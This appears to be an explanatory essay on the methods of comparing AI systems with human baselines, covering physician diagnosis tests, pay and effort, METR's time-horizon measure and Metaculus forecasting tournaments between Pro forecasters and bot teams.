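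Testers can avoid much of this by publishing scores at several time limits, ideally with a separate group of people for each limit, told what it is before they start. METR's time horizon instead expresses an AI system's ability as a task length.

### Doctors without reference books

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows how much the rules on tools can matter. It turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file provides the findings. Another model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to lead to the right treatment.

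Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain diagnosed 19.9 percent of their cases correctly on average, and the best of them got 41 percent. OpenAI's o3 got 78.6 percent. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which has o3 play a panel of five doctors who debate each step, got between about 80 and 85.5 percent, depending on how much it could spend on tests. The physicians saw only the newest 56 of the 304 cases given to the AI systems, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

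The physicians had to work without search engines, language models or any other outside help. Doctors in a clinic can search the web, read treatment guidelines, open a textbook or ask a colleague. The physicians' score of 19.9 percent therefore probably understates what they would achieve at work. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and call their human result a first approximation.

The researchers had two reasons for barring physicians from using search engines. The original cases are online, so a physician who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed AI help into the human score, and the researchers wanted to measure the physicians' own ability.

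The first reason justifies blocking open web search, but not banning textbooks printed before 2024, which can't contain cases published in 2024 and 2025. The second is reasonable if the question is what doctors know without help, but the conditions still aren't quite equal, because a language model can use what it learned from a large amount of medical writing in training, while a doctor who normally looks up rare diseases can't do so during the test.

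To match MAI-DxO, the physicians would have needed tools that quadrupled their accuracy. The non-experts in GPQA could search the web, yet they did little better than guessing. Search alone therefore probably would not have closed the physicians' 60-point gap, though diagnosis is a different task and doctors are used to looking things up.

A better test would randomly assign some physicians to work with reference books and a search tool that blocks the journal's cases and AI summaries. Comparing their scores with those of physicians denied these tools would show how much the ban lowered scores. The same experiment could give the AI system a matching search tool. Testing specialists would answer a separate question, since all 21 physicians were generalists who might refer such patients to someone else.

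Programming contests come closer to equal conditions. At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, a system built on one of Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

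An AI system can compete under the same rules as people and still have an advantage in computing power. OpenAI's system at the 2026 AtCoder finals had no internet access, but its developers added software that let it use more computing power during the contest. A person can't expand their thinking capacity in the same way. Whether that should count against the system depends on the purpose of the comparison, but a report should at least state how much computing power each system used.

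### Pay and effort

A person who isn't trying can score far below their ability. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave a maths test to school students in the United States and Shanghai. Just before starting, some students learned that they would receive about $25 and lose a dollar for every question they got wrong or left blank. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort. American scores rose substantially, while Shanghai scores hardly changed, probably because students there were already trying hard. The researchers estimated that full effort would move the United States from 36th to 19th place in the international PISA ranking for maths.

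Likewise, if baseliners have little reason to try, their scores will be too low and the AI system will look better than it should. The bias may also differ between groups, as it did between the two countries, so testers can't correct for it by adding the same number of points to every human score.

Payment helps only if it rewards care. Suppose a careful answer takes five minutes and is right 70 percent of the time, while a quick one takes one minute and is right half the time:

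| Payment | Careful worker | Quick worker |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per question, no limit on questions | $24 an hour | $120 an hour |
| $2 per correct answer, no limit on questions | $16.80 an hour | $60 an hour |
| $2 per correct answer, 60 questions only | $84 for five hours | $60 for one hour |
| $10 per correct answer, 60 questions only | $420 for five hours | $300 for one hour |

Under the first two rules, people earn more by rushing, even when the testers pay only for correct answers. With a fixed set of questions, careful work earns more in total, but the four extra hours yield only 12 more correct answers. At $2 per correct answer, that is $6 an hour. At $10, it is $30 an hour, which might be enough for a student but not for a specialist. An hourly wage with a bonus for accuracy would remove most of the reason to rush.

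Instructions can have a similar effect without money. Nori and colleagues set no time limit, but asked their physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study. The physicians averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes per case, or about seven hours of work. Some may have spent less time on a case than they would on a real patient with the same symptoms. Because each physician saw the cases in a random order, comparing early cases with late ones would show whether accuracy fell as they went on.

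Competing against a machine can make people try harder or less hard. Volunteers who challenge chess bots for fun may play carelessly, as critics of the Google DeepMind network's rating suspected. In Tokyo, by contrast, Dębiak said that being close to the model's score "pushed me to give everything." The 2026 final offered a first prize of a million yen, plus 600,000 yen if the winner also beat the AI. Casual games and finals like these therefore produce very different human baselines, even for equally skilled players.

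Testers can check for low effort by offering a larger bonus to a randomly chosen half of the human participants. If that half scores clearly higher, the baseline at the original pay was too low. If the halves score the same, the original pay was probably sufficient, although the bonus may have been too small to matter.

AI systems also sometimes need prompting to use all their time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) cites a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train other models. According to the note, a person prompted GPT-5.5 to continue every time it stopped early. If testers do this for a model, they should also give people a reason to use their full time.

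### Whether tirelessness should count

Correcting human scores for fatigue might seem wrong, because AI systems don't get tired. Comparing them with well-rested people could hide this advantage, which is one of the main reasons to use them.

Whether to test people when they are fresh or tired depends on what the comparison is meant to predict. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 percent of the errors in a set of documents when fresh, falling steadily to 60 percent after ten hours, while an AI system finds 72 percent throughout. The reviewer averages 70 percent over the ten hours, so an employer who needs one reviewer to work the whole shift would do better with the system. For the first four hours, however, the reviewer finds more errors. Someone who wants to know which is better at recognising errors should compare them when the reviewer is fresh.

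The employer could also hire two reviewers for five hours each, who would average 75 percent and beat the system. A test meant to predict results at work therefore has to match the job's actual conditions, including its breaks and shifts. Testing one exhausted person for ten hours may also predict those results poorly.

AI agents also do not always work steadily, even though they do not tire. *OWE-Bench* told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had four hours to design an aircraft, but the model often stopped after about one. Some agents continued past their best design and submitted a worse one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an agent that tried six approaches to a research problem and ruled out each of them within 14 hours. It had another 110 hours but never changed its approach again.

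## Measuring AI by the time people need for a task

METR's time horizon uses the time people need for a task as a measure of its difficulty. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then checks how often an AI agent succeeds at each one. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has an even chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. This figure refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long o3 can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

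The horizon comes from fitting a logistic curve to the agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. The curve depends on the difference between the logarithms of t and h, so increasing t from one hour to two changes that difference as much as increasing it from ten to twenty. The formula has the same form as the Elo formula, with tasks as the opponents and the logarithm of human time as each task's rating.

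Suppose two models came out a year apart, both with a β of 1, and had these success rates:

| Human time | Older model | Newer model | Human time if people were three times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 50% | 80% | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 20% | 50% | 12 hours |

The older model's horizon is 1 hour and the newer model's is 4 hours, so the horizon doubled twice in a year. If METR had timed people who took three times as long on every task, the models' success rates would have been the same, but the horizons would have been 3 and 12 hours. The newer model's horizon would still be four times as long and the doubling time would still be six months, just as adding a constant to every rating in a chess pool leaves the differences between ratings unchanged.

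The table also lists the older model's 80% horizon as 15 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model's even chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

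### The people METR timed

The original 170 tasks included 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, such as picking out which file is likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks lasting from a minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks in a custom web app, because the usual setup adds seconds of delay to each task.

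Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total:

| Tasks | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 558 | 286 (51%) |
| Single steps | 249 | 236 (95%) |

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded at it, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. RE-Bench tasks are an exception because people had a fixed eight hours for each one. METR counts them all as eight-hour tasks, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

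Researchers estimated the human time for 21 HCAST tasks instead of measuring it. Such estimates became more important in January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that should take people eight hours or more had measured times.

Measured and estimated task times are both imprecise. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) calculated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

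### Timing only the people who succeed

Nearly half the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR left these failed attempts out of the human times. Kwa and colleagues thought many of the failures had little to do with how hard the task was. Some people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

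Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose half the people who try a task need 2 hours and the other half need 8, but everyone gives up after 4. Only the faster half finish, so the task counts as 2 hours long. If everyone had kept going, the geometric mean would have been 4 hours. On a shorter task that takes the same two groups 10 and 40 minutes, nobody gives up, and the recorded time is correctly 20 minutes. The longer task really takes 12 times as long as the shorter one, but METR would record it as taking 6 times as long.

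The bias affects the growth rate of models' horizons as well as their level. Baseliners failed most often on the longest tasks, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that their method may understate how quickly models are improving. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking the failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

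Random error in the human times has the opposite effect. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models' horizons too long. One correction METR tried shortened leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the baseliners and got about 1.5 hours, even though METR would pay them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore exceeds the baseliners' measured horizon, but this is weak evidence that it is better than they are at the tasks.

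### Contractors and maintainers

METR also compared its contractors with the people who maintained one of its own code repositories. Both groups worked on the same real issues, and maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that they could use the solution as it was:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
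| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often had to learn about the tools in the repository first, while the maintainers already knew the code. Four issues are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the contractors' solutions to two of them still needed changes.

The AI agents, which ran on models from 2024, did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Issue 11 required only simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the models failed to complete it in about 30 runs. The models knew the tools better than the contractors did but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

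Contractor time is the right scale for deciding whether to give a self-contained job to an AI agent or to a freelancer who has never seen the project. METR recommends reading its horizons as what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time. If the ratio from these issues held more widely, a two-hour horizon in contractor time would be about 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time.

Maintainer time is the right scale for judging whether an agent would save an experienced developer any work. The time spent checking the agent's solution also counts, and METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to grade one. If a fix takes five minutes by hand, an agent would have to get it right 70 percent of the time to break even.

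### Models that exceed the timed tasks

METR's estimates from early 2026 became much less precise as the horizons grew. The figures in this table come from METR in January and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
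| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first three estimates predate a correction in March that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure of 12 hours literally. No task was longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the top of that interval. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

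When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its success falls to 50 percent, lies beyond the data and has to be estimated by extending the fitted curve. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 75 percent of eight-hour tasks. Extending the curve gives a horizon of 64 hours. If the model had instead succeeded at 95 percent of the one-hour tasks, the curve would be steeper and the horizon only about 28 hours.

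METR found the same effect in real data. When it counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. Without the public tasks, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this removed RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

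Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes many hours of work. If half of all attempts run the full time and fail, three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 240 hours, nearly a tenth of all the human time in the original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead predicts human times from models' results, without a new human study for each test. Its predictions would also be extrapolations for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

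METR updated its evaluations in November 2026. The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

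### Objections to human time as a scale

The time people need for a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial problems are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI quickly does some tasks that take people a very long time. METR accepts that other factors matter and expects time horizons to differ between fields.

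Even within METR's tasks, equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In its March note, METR had listed separating AI difficulty from human time as a possible refinement and thought it unlikely to move the results outside their intervals. That assessment covers the size of the horizons but leaves open whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress.

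Another objection is that the tasks are too tidy. A program can score all of the original ones, and none involves working with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. But success rates improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks, which supports the trend within the range of messiness tested.

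METR's November update went further and tested judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates METR's 80% horizons to newer models and gets values 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's times are those of staff who know the project, and contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, that difference would explain much of the 33-fold gap and leave a factor of about two to seven. Messier work could account for some of the rest. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

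Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference between contractors and staff can't explain this, because it wouldn't change the growth rate. But four months is a short period, and staff may give models harder work as the models improve.

### The effect of timing different people

The length of a horizon depends on which people were timed. A 12-hour horizon would have been 6 hours if METR had timed people who were twice as fast. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

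The growth rate stays the same if the new comparison group is faster or slower by the same factor on short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, changing how human times were treated always changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The choice of tasks mattered more, since using METR's larger suite shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

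Forecasts are less sensitive to the choice of people than the horizons themselves are. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, in a forecast starting from OpenAI's o1, halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by about 0.6 years. If horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

The ratio between two groups' times isn't always constant across tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors try six of the issues. On the four easiest, the contractors averaged 33 minutes, against an estimate of about 4. On two longer ones, they averaged 132 minutes, close to the estimate of 120. From the easy issues to the longer ones, contractor time therefore doubles twice, while estimated time doubles almost five times.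 Using the estimates, AI time horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the underestimated times for easy issues may explain the difference.

The same problem could affect METR's own tasks if more skilled baseliners did the harder ones. Going from 15 minutes to 8 hours is five doublings. If the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 15-minute ones, the same range would be six doublings for people of constant skill, and models would be improving 20 percent faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

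## Comparing individuals, teams and averaged forecasts

METR timed people who worked alone. Forecasting studies often compare AI systems with a group's combined forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's individual forecasts. Comparing teams instead of individuals can change the result. In the spring 2026 tournament, nine of Metaculus's ten Pro Forecasters outscored every bot, but the Pros as a team finished only slightly ahead of a team of ten bots.

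### Why an average beats most of its members

Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 90, 70 and 50 percent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70 percent, which has a squared error of only 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the average squared distance between the three forecasts and 70 percent. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the general rule for squared errors:

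error of the average forecast = average error of the members − spread of their forecasts

The spread is never negative, so the average forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average, and better whenever they disagree.

The forecaster who said 90 percent still beat the average on this question, but someone else may come closest on the next one. If the members are about equally good, few of them stay ahead of the average over many questions, but a member who is much better than the rest can. For example, Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus, this median has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

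### The effect of similar errors

Averaging helps less when forecasters make the same mistakes. If N forecasters are equally good and none of them is systematically too high or too low, the error variance of their average is

s²(r + (1 − r)/N)

where s² is the error variance of one forecaster and r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The formula comes from adding up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², then dividing by N².

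With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is s²(0.5 + 0.05), or 0.55s². The typical size of an error falls by 26 percent, because the square root of 0.55 is 0.74. Ten forecasters with unrelated errors would get the variance down to 0.1s². At a correlation of 0.5, no number of forecasters can get it below 0.5s², and ten of them are worth only 1.8 independent ones (1/0.55). The remaining variance, as a share of one forecaster's, is:

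| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The last row matches a result for language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For people, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because these are old models that worked only from the question and its background text, and the human range comes from other research. The correlation also depends on the questions, since a surprising event pushes everyone's error in the same direction. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts does not remove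 a bias they all share.

Repeated runs of one model are likely to be even more alike, since they differ mainly in the random choice of words. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) ran four models ten times each on ranking business ventures. Combining the runs gave small and inconsistent gains, and ten runs of a weaker model did not match a stronger one. People show a milder version of this effect. Averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, according to research cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026).

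A weaker forecaster can improve an average more than a stronger one, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out. Averaging two equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 leaves 95 percent of the error variance of either one alone. If the second forecaster instead has 1.5 times the first one's variance but uncorrelated errors, the average has only 62.5 percent of the first one's variance.

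Aitchison and colleagues found this pattern when they tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

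### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus's FutureEval tournament of spring 2026 had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects such as elections, company results and the climate. Ten Pros forecast 99 of those questions. They had three days for each question, could see one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots made their forecasts in the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

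For each team, Metaculus took the median forecast on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and an average on numeric ones. It then compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to what actually happened:

bot team's score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the Pros gave 60 percent to the outcome and the bots gave 50, the bot team scored −18. A score of 0 means equal accuracy. Metaculus reports that the bot team averaged −1.25, roughly as if it had given 59.3 percent wherever the Pros gave 60. In the second quarter of 2025, its average of −20.03 had corresponded to about 49 percent against 60. The results so far are:

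| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval follows approximately from the p-value of 0.935 given there.

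The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be chance, but the change from spring to summer could be (p = 0.784). Neither 2026 result establishes parity. The spring interval includes both a Pro lead of almost 5 points and a bot lead of more than 2. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, so it is weaker evidence of parity than its closeness to zero suggests.

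An average near zero can also hide differences between questions. In spring, the Pro team did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bot team won many of its questions by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the other two types, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

### Why nearly every Pro could beat every bot

Metaculus also ranked people and bots as individuals on the 99 shared questions, by the sum of their peer scores, which measure accuracy relative to everyone else. These are some of the spring results:

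| Forecaster | Questions | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro A (1st) | 99 | 2,505 | 25.3 |
| Pro I (9th) | 98 | 2,016 | 20.6 |
| GreeneiBot2 (10th) | 94 | 1,926 | 20.5 |
| Preseen-Atlas (11th) | 97 | 1,871 | 19.3 |
| Pro J (12th) | 99 | 1,840 | 18.6 |
| Preseen-Chestnut (15th) | 71 | 1,644 | 23.2 |

The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points per question. Six members of the bot team finished in the top 20, and they averaged 18.0. The gap between these individuals was therefore 4.6 points, compared with 1.25 between the teams. The other four bots on the team had lower totals, so the gap between all the members was probably larger. Combining forecasts must have helped the bots much more than it helped the Pros.

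The most likely reason is that the Pros had already shared what they knew. A Pro who had read nine other forecasts could correct a mistake before the question closed, which improved that Pro's own score but left fewer errors to cancel out in the median. The bots worked separately. Their errors were hardly independent, since the leading bot makers who answered a survey all used recent versions of GPT-5, but the bots used different systems for research and forecasting.

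The averaging formula shows that this is enough to produce both results. For example, using invented numbers, if each Pro has an error variance of 1 and each bot has one of 1.2, every Pro is better than every bot. But if the correlation between errors is 0.9 among Pros and 0.75 among bots, the variances of the team averages are close, at 0.91 for the Pros and 0.93 for the bots. Metaculus's report does not give the real correlations.

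The individual ranking is also less decisive than "nine of ten" suggests. If GreeneiBot2 had scored its usual average on the five questions it did not answer, its total would have been about 2,029 points, just ahead of Pro I. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 questions, which may have been easier for it than the rest. Most of the leading individuals' averages are uncertain by 6 points or more either way. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous because luck is likely to put some individuals in the wrong order when a ranking includes so many.

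Wilson reports that in summer only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and that Pros took six of the top ten places. The individual ranking changed much more than the team score.

### Choosing the team

The size of the bot team also affected the score. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the best of them had four members, although the differences between these sizes could easily be chance. Scores got worse beyond ten members and levelled off at around 50 members. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

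The averaging formula predicts that larger teams always do better, provided their members are equally good. But Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new member tended to be weaker than the last. A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but a majority of them can move it substantially. If ten good bots forecast 80 percent and twenty weaker ones forecast 60, the median is 60. The same applies to people, so the median of a large public crowd may be much easier to beat than the median of ten Pros.

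Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured the bots. If all 173 bots were equally good and luck moved each one's average by about 3 points, roughly what the published intervals imply, the ten highest scorers would appear about 6 points better than they were. Part of that luck would carry over into their combined forecast, and a few points would have been enough to turn the Pros' narrow lead into a defeat.

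This was a real risk, because four of the ten best bots on the shared questions were not on the team. In its report on the 2025 tournament, Metaculus compared its method to a "qualification tournament" and pointed out that the Pros had also earned their places in earlier competitions.

The same caution applies to team size. Choosing the four-bot team to represent AI now would mean picking it for its score on the same questions used to judge it. Aitchison and colleagues likewise chose the best of 101 combinations on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so its advantage over the others is probably somewhat overstated.

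### Four possible comparisons

A study can put one system or several on the AI side, and one person or several on the human side. Each combination answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one person | Which is the better forecaster? | Nine of ten Pros outscored every bot in spring |
| One system, many people | Can one system replace a panel? | The top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team |
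| Many systems, one person | Is a combined AI forecast better than asking one expert? | Bot team against a typical Pro |
| Many systems, many people | Which side's combined forecast is better? | The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pro team |

Metaculus's report doesn't compare a bot team with a single Pro, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. The top bot, GreeneiBot2, was 4.5 points behind the Pro team and about 2.1 behind the average Pro, so the average Pro was about 2.4 points behind the Pro team. The bot team was only 1.25 points behind the Pro team, or about one point ahead of the average Pro. That lead is well within the range of chance, but the best estimates from this one tournament place the average Pro ahead of the top bot and behind the bot team.

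Results from the other designs can also seem to contradict each other when they are compatible. ForecastBench compares single AI systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, which is harder to beat than most of the group's members. The Metaculus Cup leaderboard instead ranks bots and people individually. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on 20 August 2026 with 661 points, while the best person had 621. (De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting bots.) A bot at the top of that leaderboard has outscored every person on it but might still lose to their median forecast.

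*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from the combined forecast of 925 people. The study used only 31 questions, so it could have missed a sizeable difference. It also compared the models with a large tournament crowd, which is a different standard from a small team chosen for its record.

### Whether a system of many model calls counts as one

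People who build or use forecasting bots can argue that the number of model calls inside a system is irrelevant because the customer asks one question and gets one forecast, much as a patient gets one diagnosis from a doctor who has considered several. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it is that the rate of colds will be halved by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it returned a single answer of 7 percent, at a cost of $8.

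Cost makes this argument stronger. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. At $8 each, ten AI forecasts would cost $80. A buyer who can afford ten bots but not ten experts has good reason to compare a bot team with one person, or with no expert forecast.

People can work in teams too, and a firm that sells the median forecast of its ten forecasters also offers one product. If the AI side may combine any number of forecasts, a claim to have beaten the best human forecasting should involve a human team that was free to do the same. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools." Because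 their prediction covers teams, a bot that beat every Pro individually would not refute it.

Teamwork seems to help the Pros. The Pros whom Metaculus asked in 2025 said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's forecasting habits had helped them more than AI tools had. A baseline of superforecasters who worked alone would not include that benefit.

The product argument is sound for someone deciding what to buy, as long as the human option is also something that person could buy for the same money and in the same time. It doesn't show whether one model reasons about the future better than one person. Testing that would require a single run of the model and a person working alone, and FutureEval's individual ranking has neither. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and combine the answers, and the bot nostreambot takes the median of several companies' models.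 The Pros could see each other's forecasts.

Metaculus could separate these effects by having each Pro submit a private forecast before seeing the others' forecasts, and by asking bot makers to record their first run as well as their final answer. The private forecasts would show how accurate Pros are alone and how strongly their errors are correlated. Comparing the private forecasts with the final ones would show how much the discussion helped.

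## Comparing new AI systems with old human results

In Metaculus's tournaments, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, but ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026, though the two groups had answered none of the same questions.

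The institute that runs ForecastBench planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. In early December, the 2024 round was still the only one with published results.

### The 2024 human round

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions picked at random from the set of 200. They worked alone for roughly the first half. After that they could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and answer more of them. Each question received at least three forecasts and eight on average, so each person answered about 40 questions on average.

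The 500 members of the public came from the recruitment site Prolific and from Facebook advertisements. They had one hour to answer 20 questions, or three minutes per question.

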